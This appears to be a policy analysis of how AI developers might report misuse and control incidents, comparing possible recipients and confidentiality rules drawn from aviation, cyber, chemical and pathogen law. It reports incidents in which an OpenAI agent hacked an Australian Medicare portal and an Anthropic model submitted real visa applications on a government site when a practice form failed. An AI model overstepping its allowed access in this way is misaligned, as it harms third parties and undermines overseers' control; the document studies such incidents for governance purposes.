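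The US railway regulator copied this arrangement, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those later left because they thought the system ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so Wei and Heim doubt that they would be easier to recruit.

Reports of AI misuse need a recipient that can act against a suspect, which aviation reports mostly do not. A pilot who reports a near-miss to NASA wants other pilots to learn from it, but a developer that reports a poisoning plot wants someone to find the poisoner, which NASA could not do. The developer also needs to trust that the recipient will not use the report against it. An office that cannot fine developers but can call in the police at any hour would meet both needs.

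Members of the public will seldom report a problem to the government first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to a public authority. Someone who sees a friend planning an attack with a chatbot may likewise write to the chatbot's developer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers set up channels for reports from outsiders, and the same advice would suit misuse.

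### OpenAI's email to Australia

In September 2026 OpenAI told Australia about a break-in at a government website by writing to a mailbox for public tip-offs. The break-in was a control incident. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. On June 18, US time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

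Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. Services Australia, which runs the portal, received OpenAI's email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

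Staff at the agency did not notice the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began to test the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted the agency could have managed the mailbox better, since staff checked it only once a day and it attracted hoaxes.

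The mailbox caused only a small part of the delay. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to report it, and the message then took nine days to reach the top of the government. A named contact would have shortened the nine days, and perhaps the 29 as well, if OpenAI's staff had hesitated because they did not know whom to tell. In misuse cases, the time after a report is sent matters most, because a developer may discover a poisoning plot while the plotter is still typing, and people could die if the report sits unread in a mailbox for a day and a half.

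The choice of mailbox also affected how staff understood the message. Services Australia had set it up for the public to report weaknesses in its websites, so OpenAI's email looked like another unverified tip. A duty officer who took a call from a company about its own break-in would have had more reason to alert others immediately.

OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said the company would support compulsory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

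OpenAI has been less definite about deadlines. After Singapore asked developers to share details of incidents immediately, the company promised to alert affected organisations there once it was confident that an incident had occurred. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that some authorities want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does.

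A two-stage report would satisfy both. Arnold and Llerena suggest this approach, and Wei and Heim think it may suit severe incidents. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes a finished analysis.

### Comparing the possible recipients

The ratings in this table are rough, and the last column matters mainly for information that no law compels a developer to give.

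| Recipient | Legal power | Expertise | Secret intelligence | Trust among developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State offices in California, New York and Illinois | Can require reports of qualifying incidents | Emergencies, finance and law; less on AI models | Little | Probably low since California sued OpenAI |
| AI centre at NIST, in the Commerce Department | Almost none | Strong on frontier models | Through other agencies | Fairly high, but at risk |
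| CISA | Receives compulsory reports of some cyber incidents | Strong on network defence, weak on biology | Some, mainly on cyber threats | Moderate |
| NSA | Few powers over developers | Strong on hacking and foreign states | Extensive | Mixed |
| Police and FBI | Can search, seize and arrest | Criminal investigation | Some | Enough for emergencies, less for routine exchange |
| European AI Office | Can enforce the EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Little | Limited, because it is a regulator |
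| Frontier Model Forum | None | Its members' own safety teams | None | High among members |

State offices can enforce the law, and this can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite research on laws that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Under these laws, complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average, perhaps because the laws deterred careless practices. But a developer has reason to be guarded with an office that might sue it. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses a figure that the company had given the state.

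The natural place for technical questions is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino write that the federal government's technical knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated there. They add that the centre lacks the legal authority and money its mission requires, and ask Congress to establish it in law with at least $84 million a year. Developers cooperate with the centre by choice, so its independence is important. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A developer in dispute with the White House may now hesitate to give the centre a candid account of a failure.

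CISA can warn hospitals and power companies about an intruder, and the NSA can compare the intruder's methods with those of foreign states, but neither is an obvious place to report a toxin plot. The police would need specialists in poisons to handle one. For control incidents, the October guidance names CISA and law enforcement as recipients of legally required reports, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also tells developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target.

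The European AI Office has both legal power and technical knowledge, but its procedures have gaps too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. The EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after such a notice. The Office also has no police force, so it would have to pass a case like A to a member state.

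### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The industry already has a channel of its own. Under the voluntary agreement of March 2025, the Forum's six members exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in frontier models, including jailbreaks;
- threats of unauthorised access to the models or manipulation of them, including details of the people responsible;
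- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons.

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another.

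Case C fits the first category well. Case A fits less neatly, because the second category concerns threats to the models, not threats that users pose to the public. An account holder who tries to get past the safeguards is arguably manipulating the model, but one who simply asks for help with a toxin may not be. The Forum says the first year's exchanges helped develop "practical resources for addressing misuse risks", but it does not say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another about a particular customer.

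The Forum can reach other developers faster than a government could, which matters when a banned user moves to a competitor. But SpaceX and Nvidia, which both signed the White House's AI accord, are not members, and neither is any Chinese company. The Forum is working to bring in other frontier developers and to explore sharing information with governments. Even then, it could not search a house or question a suspect, so it can complement a government recipient but not replace one.

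### The White House process

In October 2026, the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the admission by Anthropic that preceded this demand. During a test, one of the company's models was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

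The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

It is unclear whether this process will cover misuse. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the original demand as covering "rogue behavior", which suggests control incidents. The task force's plan from its October meeting also mentioned jailbreaks and "other issues", so the process may cover safeguard flaws too. Based on these descriptions, it covers case D and probably case C. Whether it covers cases A and B depends on wording that officials have not yet made public.

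The accord that six companies signed on September 29 addresses misuse by committing them to internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But companies can monitor for such threats without reporting them. A separate federal group, covered in Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), shares software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, not information about people who misuse the systems.

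By early December the reporting process had not appeared in public. At a task force meeting in November, Michael spoke of continuing work with companies on reporting protocols, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account based on Bloomberg's reporting. On December 3 officials and companies agreed on dates for outside auditors, board reviews and internal controls. The summary of the White House statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives no date for a reporting process.

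Reporting may become compulsory. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the task force, calls incident reporting a central priority and cites the visa applications as a reason to consider making it a legal duty. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

Officials have alternated between threats and incentives. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. At the November meeting, task force officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, because the existing approach might discourage companies from sharing important information. Limiting liability is closer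 to what worked in aviation. Developers may still hesitate to share information through a process designed by an official who has threatened them.

### Proposals for a federal hub

Several proposals would combine the strengths of different agencies. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to be the federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. That office would collect secret intelligence about hostile groups, while NIST's centre would supply what it learns from industry reports and outside tests of models. The office would then send usable warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend against attacks.

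Their plan also sends information back to companies, through channels for different levels of secrecy. This would give companies information they now lack. In the biology cases that Anthropic published in September, the company could see what the scientists asked Claude but could not easily judge whether their institutes had weapons programmes, which an intelligence officer might know. The memo also proposes a reserve of experts with security clearance, whom the government could call on when an incident passes a defined level of severity. This would help because few agencies can keep a specialist in every dangerous pathogen on duty overnight.

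Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, mainly to fill the gap in sharing information about biological threats. Hersman concedes that trust is low after the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but wants the government and developers to build their working relationship before the next crisis.

An earlier scheme, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2024, covered dangerous capabilities rather than incidents. Developers and others who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass significant reports to the agencies best able to prepare a defence. Misuse reports could go through the same structure, but they would contain information about individuals, so the coordinator would need stricter rules on who may read them.

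The main weakness of a hub in the intelligence office is that it would hold reports about ordinary customers, most of them innocent. US law limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, and foreign users would also have good reason to object. Clayton would also lead both the hub and the task force that disciplines developers. It would be safer for a civilian office to receive the reports and remove names where possible, and for the intelligence office to answer specific questions about them.

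Ortega proposes a single agency that both receives the reports and gives developers orders. Developers would then know whom to call, but they would be less candid because the agency would also regulate them, a problem Wei and Heim describe. That loss of candour is acceptable for events that the law requires developers to report, but less acceptable for early suspicions that they share voluntarily.

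Wei and Heim mention two 2024 bills, one by Senators Warner and Tillis and one by Representative Ross, that would have created or explored voluntary reporting to NIST. Neither became law. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael told a conference in November 2026 that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry.

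### How many innocent people would a report include?

Even with a good recipient, a developer must still decide when to pass on a case. Suppose a developer has one billion users, of whom 100 seriously intend to carry out a chemical or biological attack. An automatic filter catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. Employees then read the flagged conversations, keeping 90 percent of the real cases and 0.1 percent of the false ones. These numbers are invented, and both stages are more accurate than a real developer could safely assume.

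| Stage | Real cases | Innocent users | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 90 | About 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| After human review | 81 | About 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

Most people the filter flags are innocent because real cases are so rare, not because the filter is inaccurate. Each stage keeps 90% of real cases and 0.1% of innocent ones, which multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a real case by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001). The odds start at about 1 to 10 million, rise to about 1 to 11,000 after the first stage, and reach about 1 to 12 after the second.

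A law that required developers to report every automatic flag would therefore send the authorities reports on about a million innocent people and only 90 dangerous ones. Human review makes the list usable, but reading a million conversations at ten minutes each would take almost 100 people working full-time for a year. Together, automatic flagging and human review also miss 19 of the 100 real cases.

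A more sensitive filter might not help. If it caught 99 percent of real cases but wrongly flagged 1 percent of other users, it would find nine more plotters but also flag nine million more innocent people. Reviewers with ten times as much to read would probably make more mistakes, and could easily miss the nine extra cases.

The real figures could be worse. The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, but a novelist's research into poisons might mislead both. Skilled attackers who disguise their requests are also more likely than careless ones to get past both the filter and the reviewers. The result also depends heavily on how many users have serious intent, which nobody knows. With 1,000 such users instead of 100, almost half the people still flagged after review would be real threats.

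### When should a case leave the company?

A one-in-13 chance that someone is planning a mass poisoning justifies a quick, discreet check by specialists, but not an arrest, a public accusation or a permanent entry in a security database. If developers had to think an attack more likely than not before reporting it, most of the 81 real cases would not reach the authorities. Developers should therefore make a first report when they have a reasonable suspicion after human review, and each more intrusive step after that should require stronger evidence.

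Outside information can quickly raise the share of reports that are real. Suppose specialists compare the 1,081 reports with records of chemical purchases and known weapons programmes, and this check keeps 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the innocent ones. About 73 real cases and 50 innocent ones would remain, so about three in five would be real. The developer cannot make this check itself, which is a strong reason to pass on cases it cannot resolve.

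Privacy rules can follow the same steps. The developer could first send the relevant conversation under a code number and give the person's name only if the specialists ask for it. The specialists could delete the records of people they clear. They should also tell the developer which reports were false alarms, because its staff need that information to get better at choosing which cases to report. If someone appears about to attack, however, the developer should give the name to the police immediately.

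A company can also pass on too few cases. Tom's Hardware reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over its technology's part in the mass shooting whose suspect the company had banned but not referred to the police. If courts penalise developers only for cases they fail to report, developers will protect themselves by reporting far more innocent people. A threshold set by law would give them some protection against claims that they reported too much or too little.

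The same threshold would not suit every kind of misuse. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists help with CBRN weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control among the few events that call for immediate escalation. For other incidents, it proposes first checking whether the event belongs to a pattern and then grading the harm on a five-level scale. Less severe cases can still move up if containing them requires several countries, if irreversible harm reaches across borders, or if a near-miss reveals a risk that other developers share.

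Under such a scheme, case A would go the same day to police with access to poison specialists, and other developers would receive enough information to recognise the account holder. In case B, the hospitals would need to be called first, without waiting for the grading, followed by CISA and the police. Officials could decide after the grading whether to involve other countries. Case C would go to the affected developers through a clearinghouse, and in case D the attacked company should be told before any government office.

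Cases that cross borders need a contact in each country. If the account holder in case A lives in Australia and the developer is in California, the US office should be able to reach an Australian duty officer at any hour, and not through a public mailbox.

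## How can reports be kept confidential without hiding failures?

Officials can keep a report confidential without hiding a failure if they protect each kind of sensitive information separately, and only for as long as it stays sensitive. US cybersecurity law is a workable model because it limits how governments and courts may use a report but leaves the company responsible for what it did. The AI laws in California and New York keep reports from the public but set few limits on how officials may use them, which gives developers a reason to write as little as possible.

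### What confidentiality protects

Suppose the developer's report on case A contains the model's answers about the toxin, a description of the filter that finally caught the account, the account holder's name, the fact that police are watching the person's home, and an admission that employees dismissed two earlier alerts. Someone has a good reason to keep each item private, but the reason and the people who shouldn't see it differ from item to item.

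| What needs protection | Whom to exclude | Suitable rule | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous details | Anyone who could misuse them | Only people who need the details to respond or make repairs may read them | Until a fix works; indefinitely for some biology |
| Trade secrets | Competitors | Officials may read them, but the company must mark and justify each one | A few years, since AI methods date quickly |
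| Users' privacy | The public, and officials with no part in the case | A code number replaces the name until someone needs it | Permanently, with deletion for people whom investigators clear |
| A live investigation | The suspect and anyone who might warn the suspect | Nobody outside the investigation learns of the case | Until an arrest or the end of the inquiry |
| The reporter's legal position | Nobody | Officials may read the report but not use it to punish the company | As long as someone could bring a case |

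To protect the reporter legally, the rules should limit how a report can be used rather than who can read it. For example, a regulator could read that employees dismissed two alerts and order better training, but could not fine the company based on that admission alone.

Failures stay hidden when officials treat all five kinds of information alike. An official who has to protect the chemical details may withhold the whole document, including the dismissed alerts, which would not help a poisoner. A reporting form can reduce this problem by putting each kind of information in a separate part, so that officials can release some parts and withhold others.

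An article in Independent Australia proposes a similar division, with fuller confidential reports for regulators and standard summaries for the public. The summaries would show what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. They could do this without naming users or giving chemical details. As a reason for care with privacy, the article cites a finding by Australia's privacy regulator that only 4 percent of Australians trust AI companies to use personal information responsibly.

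### Limited immunity in aviation

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System handles each report in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and telephone number on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the account and may call the reporter with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they warn the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without naming anyone.
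3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no record of the name.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details and add the account to a public database.

The strip becomes useful if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must not have been deliberate. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must have found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within 10 days.

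Because reporting is voluntary, the system's database can't show how often a type of error occurs. Pilots also have more reason to file a report when they suspect a controller noticed their mistake.

In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) want Congress to build something similar for AI. Their voluntary reporting hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year and would probably sit at NIST, which, like NASA, does not punish the companies it works with. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. They would keep better access to everyone else's reports only if they let the hub share redacted versions of their own with other contributors. That access would give companies a reason to contribute that does not depend on goodwill.

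Aviation's promise of anonymity excludes crimes, though, so it does not transfer well to misuse. When a report describes a criminal offence, NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name included. Nearly every report of serious misuse describes a possible crime, but the developer making the report did not commit it. A rule for AI therefore has to protect the developer's admissions while letting the police have the suspect's name.

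The FAA's waiver also protects individuals from losing their licences, but a developer mainly fears lawsuits and bad publicity, which no regulator can waive. Protection for employees transfers best to AI developers. A reviewer who wrongly closed an alert in case A could report the mistake within 10 days and keep their job, unless they had ignored the alert on purpose.

### Shared information about cyber threats and infrastructure

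A company that warns others about a cyberattack might break privacy law, lose a legal privilege or give its regulator a reason to investigate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that criminals use, and of measures for defending against attacks.

The law also protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own networks for threats, though not over the defensive measures they take, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). A company that shares an indicator keeps its right to withhold related documents from a court. The statute's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, bars a state government that receives an indicator from releasing it under the state's open-records laws or using it to regulate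 the company's lawful activity. Regulators may still use such information when they write general security rules.

WilmerHale reports that, under the law, the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, 40 times as many as in 2017. This increase does not show whether the recipients stopped more attacks.

The law's greatest weakness is that it keeps expiring. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). As of the first week of December 2026, it is due to expire on December 11. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a letter from 35 business associations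 supporting an extension. Industry groups warn that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for software flaws, which relies on the law's protections.

A developer deciding whether to share an embarrassing fact needs to know that it will stay protected through any lawsuit, so an AI law should guarantee that reports stay protected even if the law expires. The 2015 act would do little for case A anyway, because a conversation about a toxin is probably not a cyber threat indicator.

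An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, has no expiry date. It lets the owner of a power station or water system voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about a weakness. The department may not release the information under open-records laws, and if the owner submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the owner's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

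The protection covers only the information the owner volunteered. A regulator or plaintiff who obtains the same facts independently can use them, so an owner cannot hide a weakness by reporting it. The same limit would suit AI reporting.

### The cyber incident reporting law of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the closest precedent for AI because it requires reporting but restricts how governments may use the reports. Its reporting requirements are not yet in force. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed a September 2026 target for the final rule, and sent it for White House review on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

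CISA estimates that the proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including healthcare, energy and information technology. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

Case B shows how the protections would work. Suppose that one of the hospitals reports the break-in to CISA. Under the text of the act on govinfo, the following rules apply:

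- Federal agencies may use the report only for listed purposes, which include fixing security flaws, preventing a specific threat of death or serious harm, and prosecuting the attackers.
- No government may use information that it obtained solely from the report to punish or regulate the hospital, unless the regulator accepts such reports in place of its own.
- The public cannot obtain the report through open-records laws, and CISA must remove the hospital's name before it warns others.
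- Nobody may use the report as evidence in court. The same applies to drafts and other papers that the hospital wrote only to prepare the report.

A patient whose records the criminals stole can still sue the hospital, since the act blocks only lawsuits based solely on the fact that the hospital reported. The patient's lawyers can demand the server logs, emails and security contracts, because the hospital did not create them for the report.

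This distinction between a report and the underlying facts would also work well for AI. Hoefer notes that, under the US guidance of October 2026 on control incidents, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and write after-action reports. Under a rule like the one in the 2022 act, courts could still see all of these, because a developer needs them to repair its systems whether or not it reports the incident. The rule would keep from courts only the notice to the government and papers written solely for it.

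The rule has weak points. Lawyers will argue about which documents a company wrote "solely" for the report, and a cautious company may put its frankest analysis in those documents and little elsewhere. The act also lets a company designate its own report as proprietary without having to justify the label.

The 2022 act does not authorise companies to disclose anything that the Stored Communications Act forbids. That older law limits when online services may give the government the contents of users' messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Courts have not settled how it applies to conversations with an AI model. A developer that found a poisoning plot under way could probably rely on the emergency exception, but one with only a reasonable suspicion would be less sure that it applied. A law that asks developers to report suspicions needs to specify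 whether they may disclose users' conversations when they do so.

### Chemical plants and pathogens

Fields that handle dangerous materials have stricter limits on access to information. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which covered about 3,200 high-risk US plants, required each plant to assess how terrorists might attack it or steal its chemicals. The public could not read these assessments, which were restricted to people with special training and a need to know. Local emergency officials could qualify. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, which ended the government's power to inspect plants under the programme.

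Another US scheme, for chemical accidents, gives the public some access. Companies that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency how far a worst-case leak would spread and how many people live within that distance. In 1999 Congress worried that publishing these figures on the internet would help terrorists choose targets. Under the resulting compromise, anyone can read the files on paper in a federal reading room and take notes, but cannot copy them. Each reader may see the files of only ten plants a month, plus those of plants close to home. At that rate, one person would need about a century to read the files of all the roughly 12,000 plants in the scheme.

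The reading rooms work because the danger comes from collecting many files. Residents can check a nearby plant, but compiling a national list of targets is slow. A report containing a method for making a toxin is dangerous after a single reading, so a reading room would not make it safe. Reading rooms could still let vetted researchers study many redacted reports without taking copies away.

Secrecy can also keep information from officials who need it. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The owner had reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate at the site to a state health agency but not to the Department of Homeland Security, so the department's anti-terrorism programme had never assessed the depot.

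Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must report a theft, loss or release to the Federal Select Agent Program immediately and send a full form within seven days. Ortega treats this programme as one of the templates for AI. A 2002 law exempts the notices from federal open-records requests, partly to prevent people from using them to learn which laboratory holds which pathogen. The programme publishes yearly totals of these incidents without naming the laboratories.

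The totals show whether releases are becoming more common, but people living beside a laboratory cannot learn from them whether it has a poor record. The NIH has a more open rule for genetic engineering, which requires institutions to give the public the minutes of their biosafety committees on request. Both rules apply to laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, so work with such organisms does not require complete secrecy about a laboratory's conduct.

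Complete secrecy can hide deadly failures. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility and killed 68 people within six weeks, by the count that Ortega cites. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. Foreign scientists could not properly test the official account until they could interview families and map the deaths.

The pathogen rules require an immediate first notice to specialists, which is a good model for AI. Their anonymous totals would work less well for AI. A national total can keep hundreds of laboratories anonymous, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one a case concerns, or officials may withhold the case to prevent this.

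### Confidentiality in the AI laws

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and reports from employees. The text on Counsel Stack sets no end date for the exemption. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

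That list includes no foreign government and no other US state. If the account holder in case A lived in Australia, California could tell the US federal government, which might then tell the Australian government. The section doesn't stop the developer from calling the Australian police directly, which would usually be faster.

The exemption may not apply to case A, because it covers reports of critical safety incidents and a blocked attempt is not one. A developer that volunteered such a report could not be certain the state would keep it secret, although officials might find other grounds to withhold it, such as an open police investigation. The 2022 cyber law handles this better because it protects both voluntary and compulsory reports from open-records requests.

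New York's RAISE Act also exempts reports from disclosure but lets officials share them more freely. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the new state office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities at its discretion". The act does not specify whether that includes foreign entities. A report stays exempt from New York's open-records law after the office shares it, but a federal agency that receives it is subject to federal records law and would need a separate exemption to withhold the report.

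Neither state's reporting section limits the use of reports the way the 2022 cyber law does. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A developer's lawyers would therefore have to assume that a frank report could reach the official who might sue the company.

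Both states will publish anonymised totals, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's totals could also become incomplete, because the state may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, which need not require them to send California a copy. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of any report they make under the federal rule.

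Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on what they learn from companies' internal risk assessments. California, for example, omits these assessments from the list of documents that officials may forward. Arnold and Llerena argue that when the information stays in a state agency with limited authority, the public bears the burden of reporting but misses most of the benefit. They expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security.

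Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets confidentiality rules that also cover what the AI Office receives from providers of general-purpose models. Officials must protect trade secrets, national security interests and the integrity of criminal proceedings. They can still issue warnings, and companies must still give evidence when a member state's criminal law requires it.

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this clause, because the AI Office may soon hold reports that matter to American security. An agreement takes months or years to negotiate, so governments need to conclude one before the first emergency.

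### Four versions of the report in case A

These precedents suggest that the people who deal with case A should receive different versions of the same report.

| Version | What it contains | What it leaves out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, for police and poison specialists | The person's identity, the complete conversation and an estimate of how much the model helped | Trade secrets with no bearing on the case | The same day |
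| Technical, for other developers | Signs for recognising the person, and the type of safeguard that failed | The name and the answers about the toxin | Within days, once the police agree |
| Redacted, for regulators | Every date from the first request to the repair, including the two dismissed alerts | The person's identity and the hazardous details | A brief notice within 72 hours, the rest after the repair |
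| Aggregate, for the public | The type of attempt, whether the model helped, and how long the developer took to act | Anything that could identify the person or help an attacker | After the investigation, or in the next yearly total |

The police and their specialists need the exact conversation because a single question may reveal whether the person has already obtained an ingredient. They do not need to know how the developer's filters work, unless the filters affect how much of the conversation is preserved.

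Other developers need to find out whether the same person is also their customer, which they can do without exchanging names. The first developer converts the account's email address into a hash, a string of characters that is hard to turn back into the address, and shares it. The others hash their own customers' addresses the same way and look for a match. A recipient could still identify the person by testing addresses it already knows, and the method fails if the person uses a new address. The Frontier Model Forum could share this version of the report with its members, but a clearinghouse would have to send it to everyone else.

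The regulator's version of the report matters most for accountability. It should omit the chemistry but none of the developer's mistakes. If the developer edits this version itself, it could remove alerts it had dismissed and claim they were sensitive. It would be safer for the office that holds the full report to make the cuts, record the reason for each one, and let an independent reviewer compare the two versions.

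The account holder in a toxin case knows about the block but may not know that the developer called the police, and a public entry published during the investigation could reveal this. Once the investigation ends, this reason for withholding the entry no longer applies. The entry could then read: "One person sought help with a toxin over several weeks. The model gave some help. Staff dismissed two alerts, and the developer told the police 16 days after the first alert." (The 16 days are invented.) Voters could learn a good deal about the developer from this entry, which contains almost nothing a poisoner could use.

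### Secrecy, lawsuits and public scrutiny

Critics say confidential reporting can shield a company from courts and voters. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's own count of its losses of control. If OpenAI had supplied that figure in a report protected like those under the 2022 cyber law, and the state had no other source, the attorney general could not have used it to punish the company, and the public might never have learned it.

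But developers have a legitimate worry that candid reports will be used against them in court. Hoefer points out that such a report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. A company that expects this will ask its lawyers to write the report, and because SB 53 asks for a "short and plain statement", they can easily reveal very little.

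The 2022 act's distinction between a report and the underlying facts answers much of both objections, because a developer could report frankly and its victims could still sue if it had been negligent. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape the consequences of a failure by being the first to describe it. Even if the law only limits how reports can be used, some plaintiffs will never learn which logs to demand, because they can't see the report. A public entry about each case would reduce this problem by showing that something happened and roughly when.

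A developer that deliberately conceals a case should lose the protection. The FAA's waiver already excludes deliberate violations, and the article in Independent Australia similarly calls for rules that distinguish responsible reporting from concealment. A developer that knew about case A for two months and reported it only after a journalist called should not get the same protection as one that reported it within a day.

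Legal protection might increase reporting, but it is uncertain by how much. Few railway companies joined NASA's confidential scheme, for example, and Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents. Where reporting is compulsory, protection probably affects the frankness of reports more than their number.

Secrecy also deprives outside experts of facts. After the breach of Hugging Face, academics, rival companies' employees and online sceptics analysed the public information and identified questions that officials should ask. Arnold and Llerena expect the investigation to go substantially better as a result. Few of them work for a government, so a confidential report would not have reached most of these outside experts. Non-disclosure agreements can stop some of the others from speaking.

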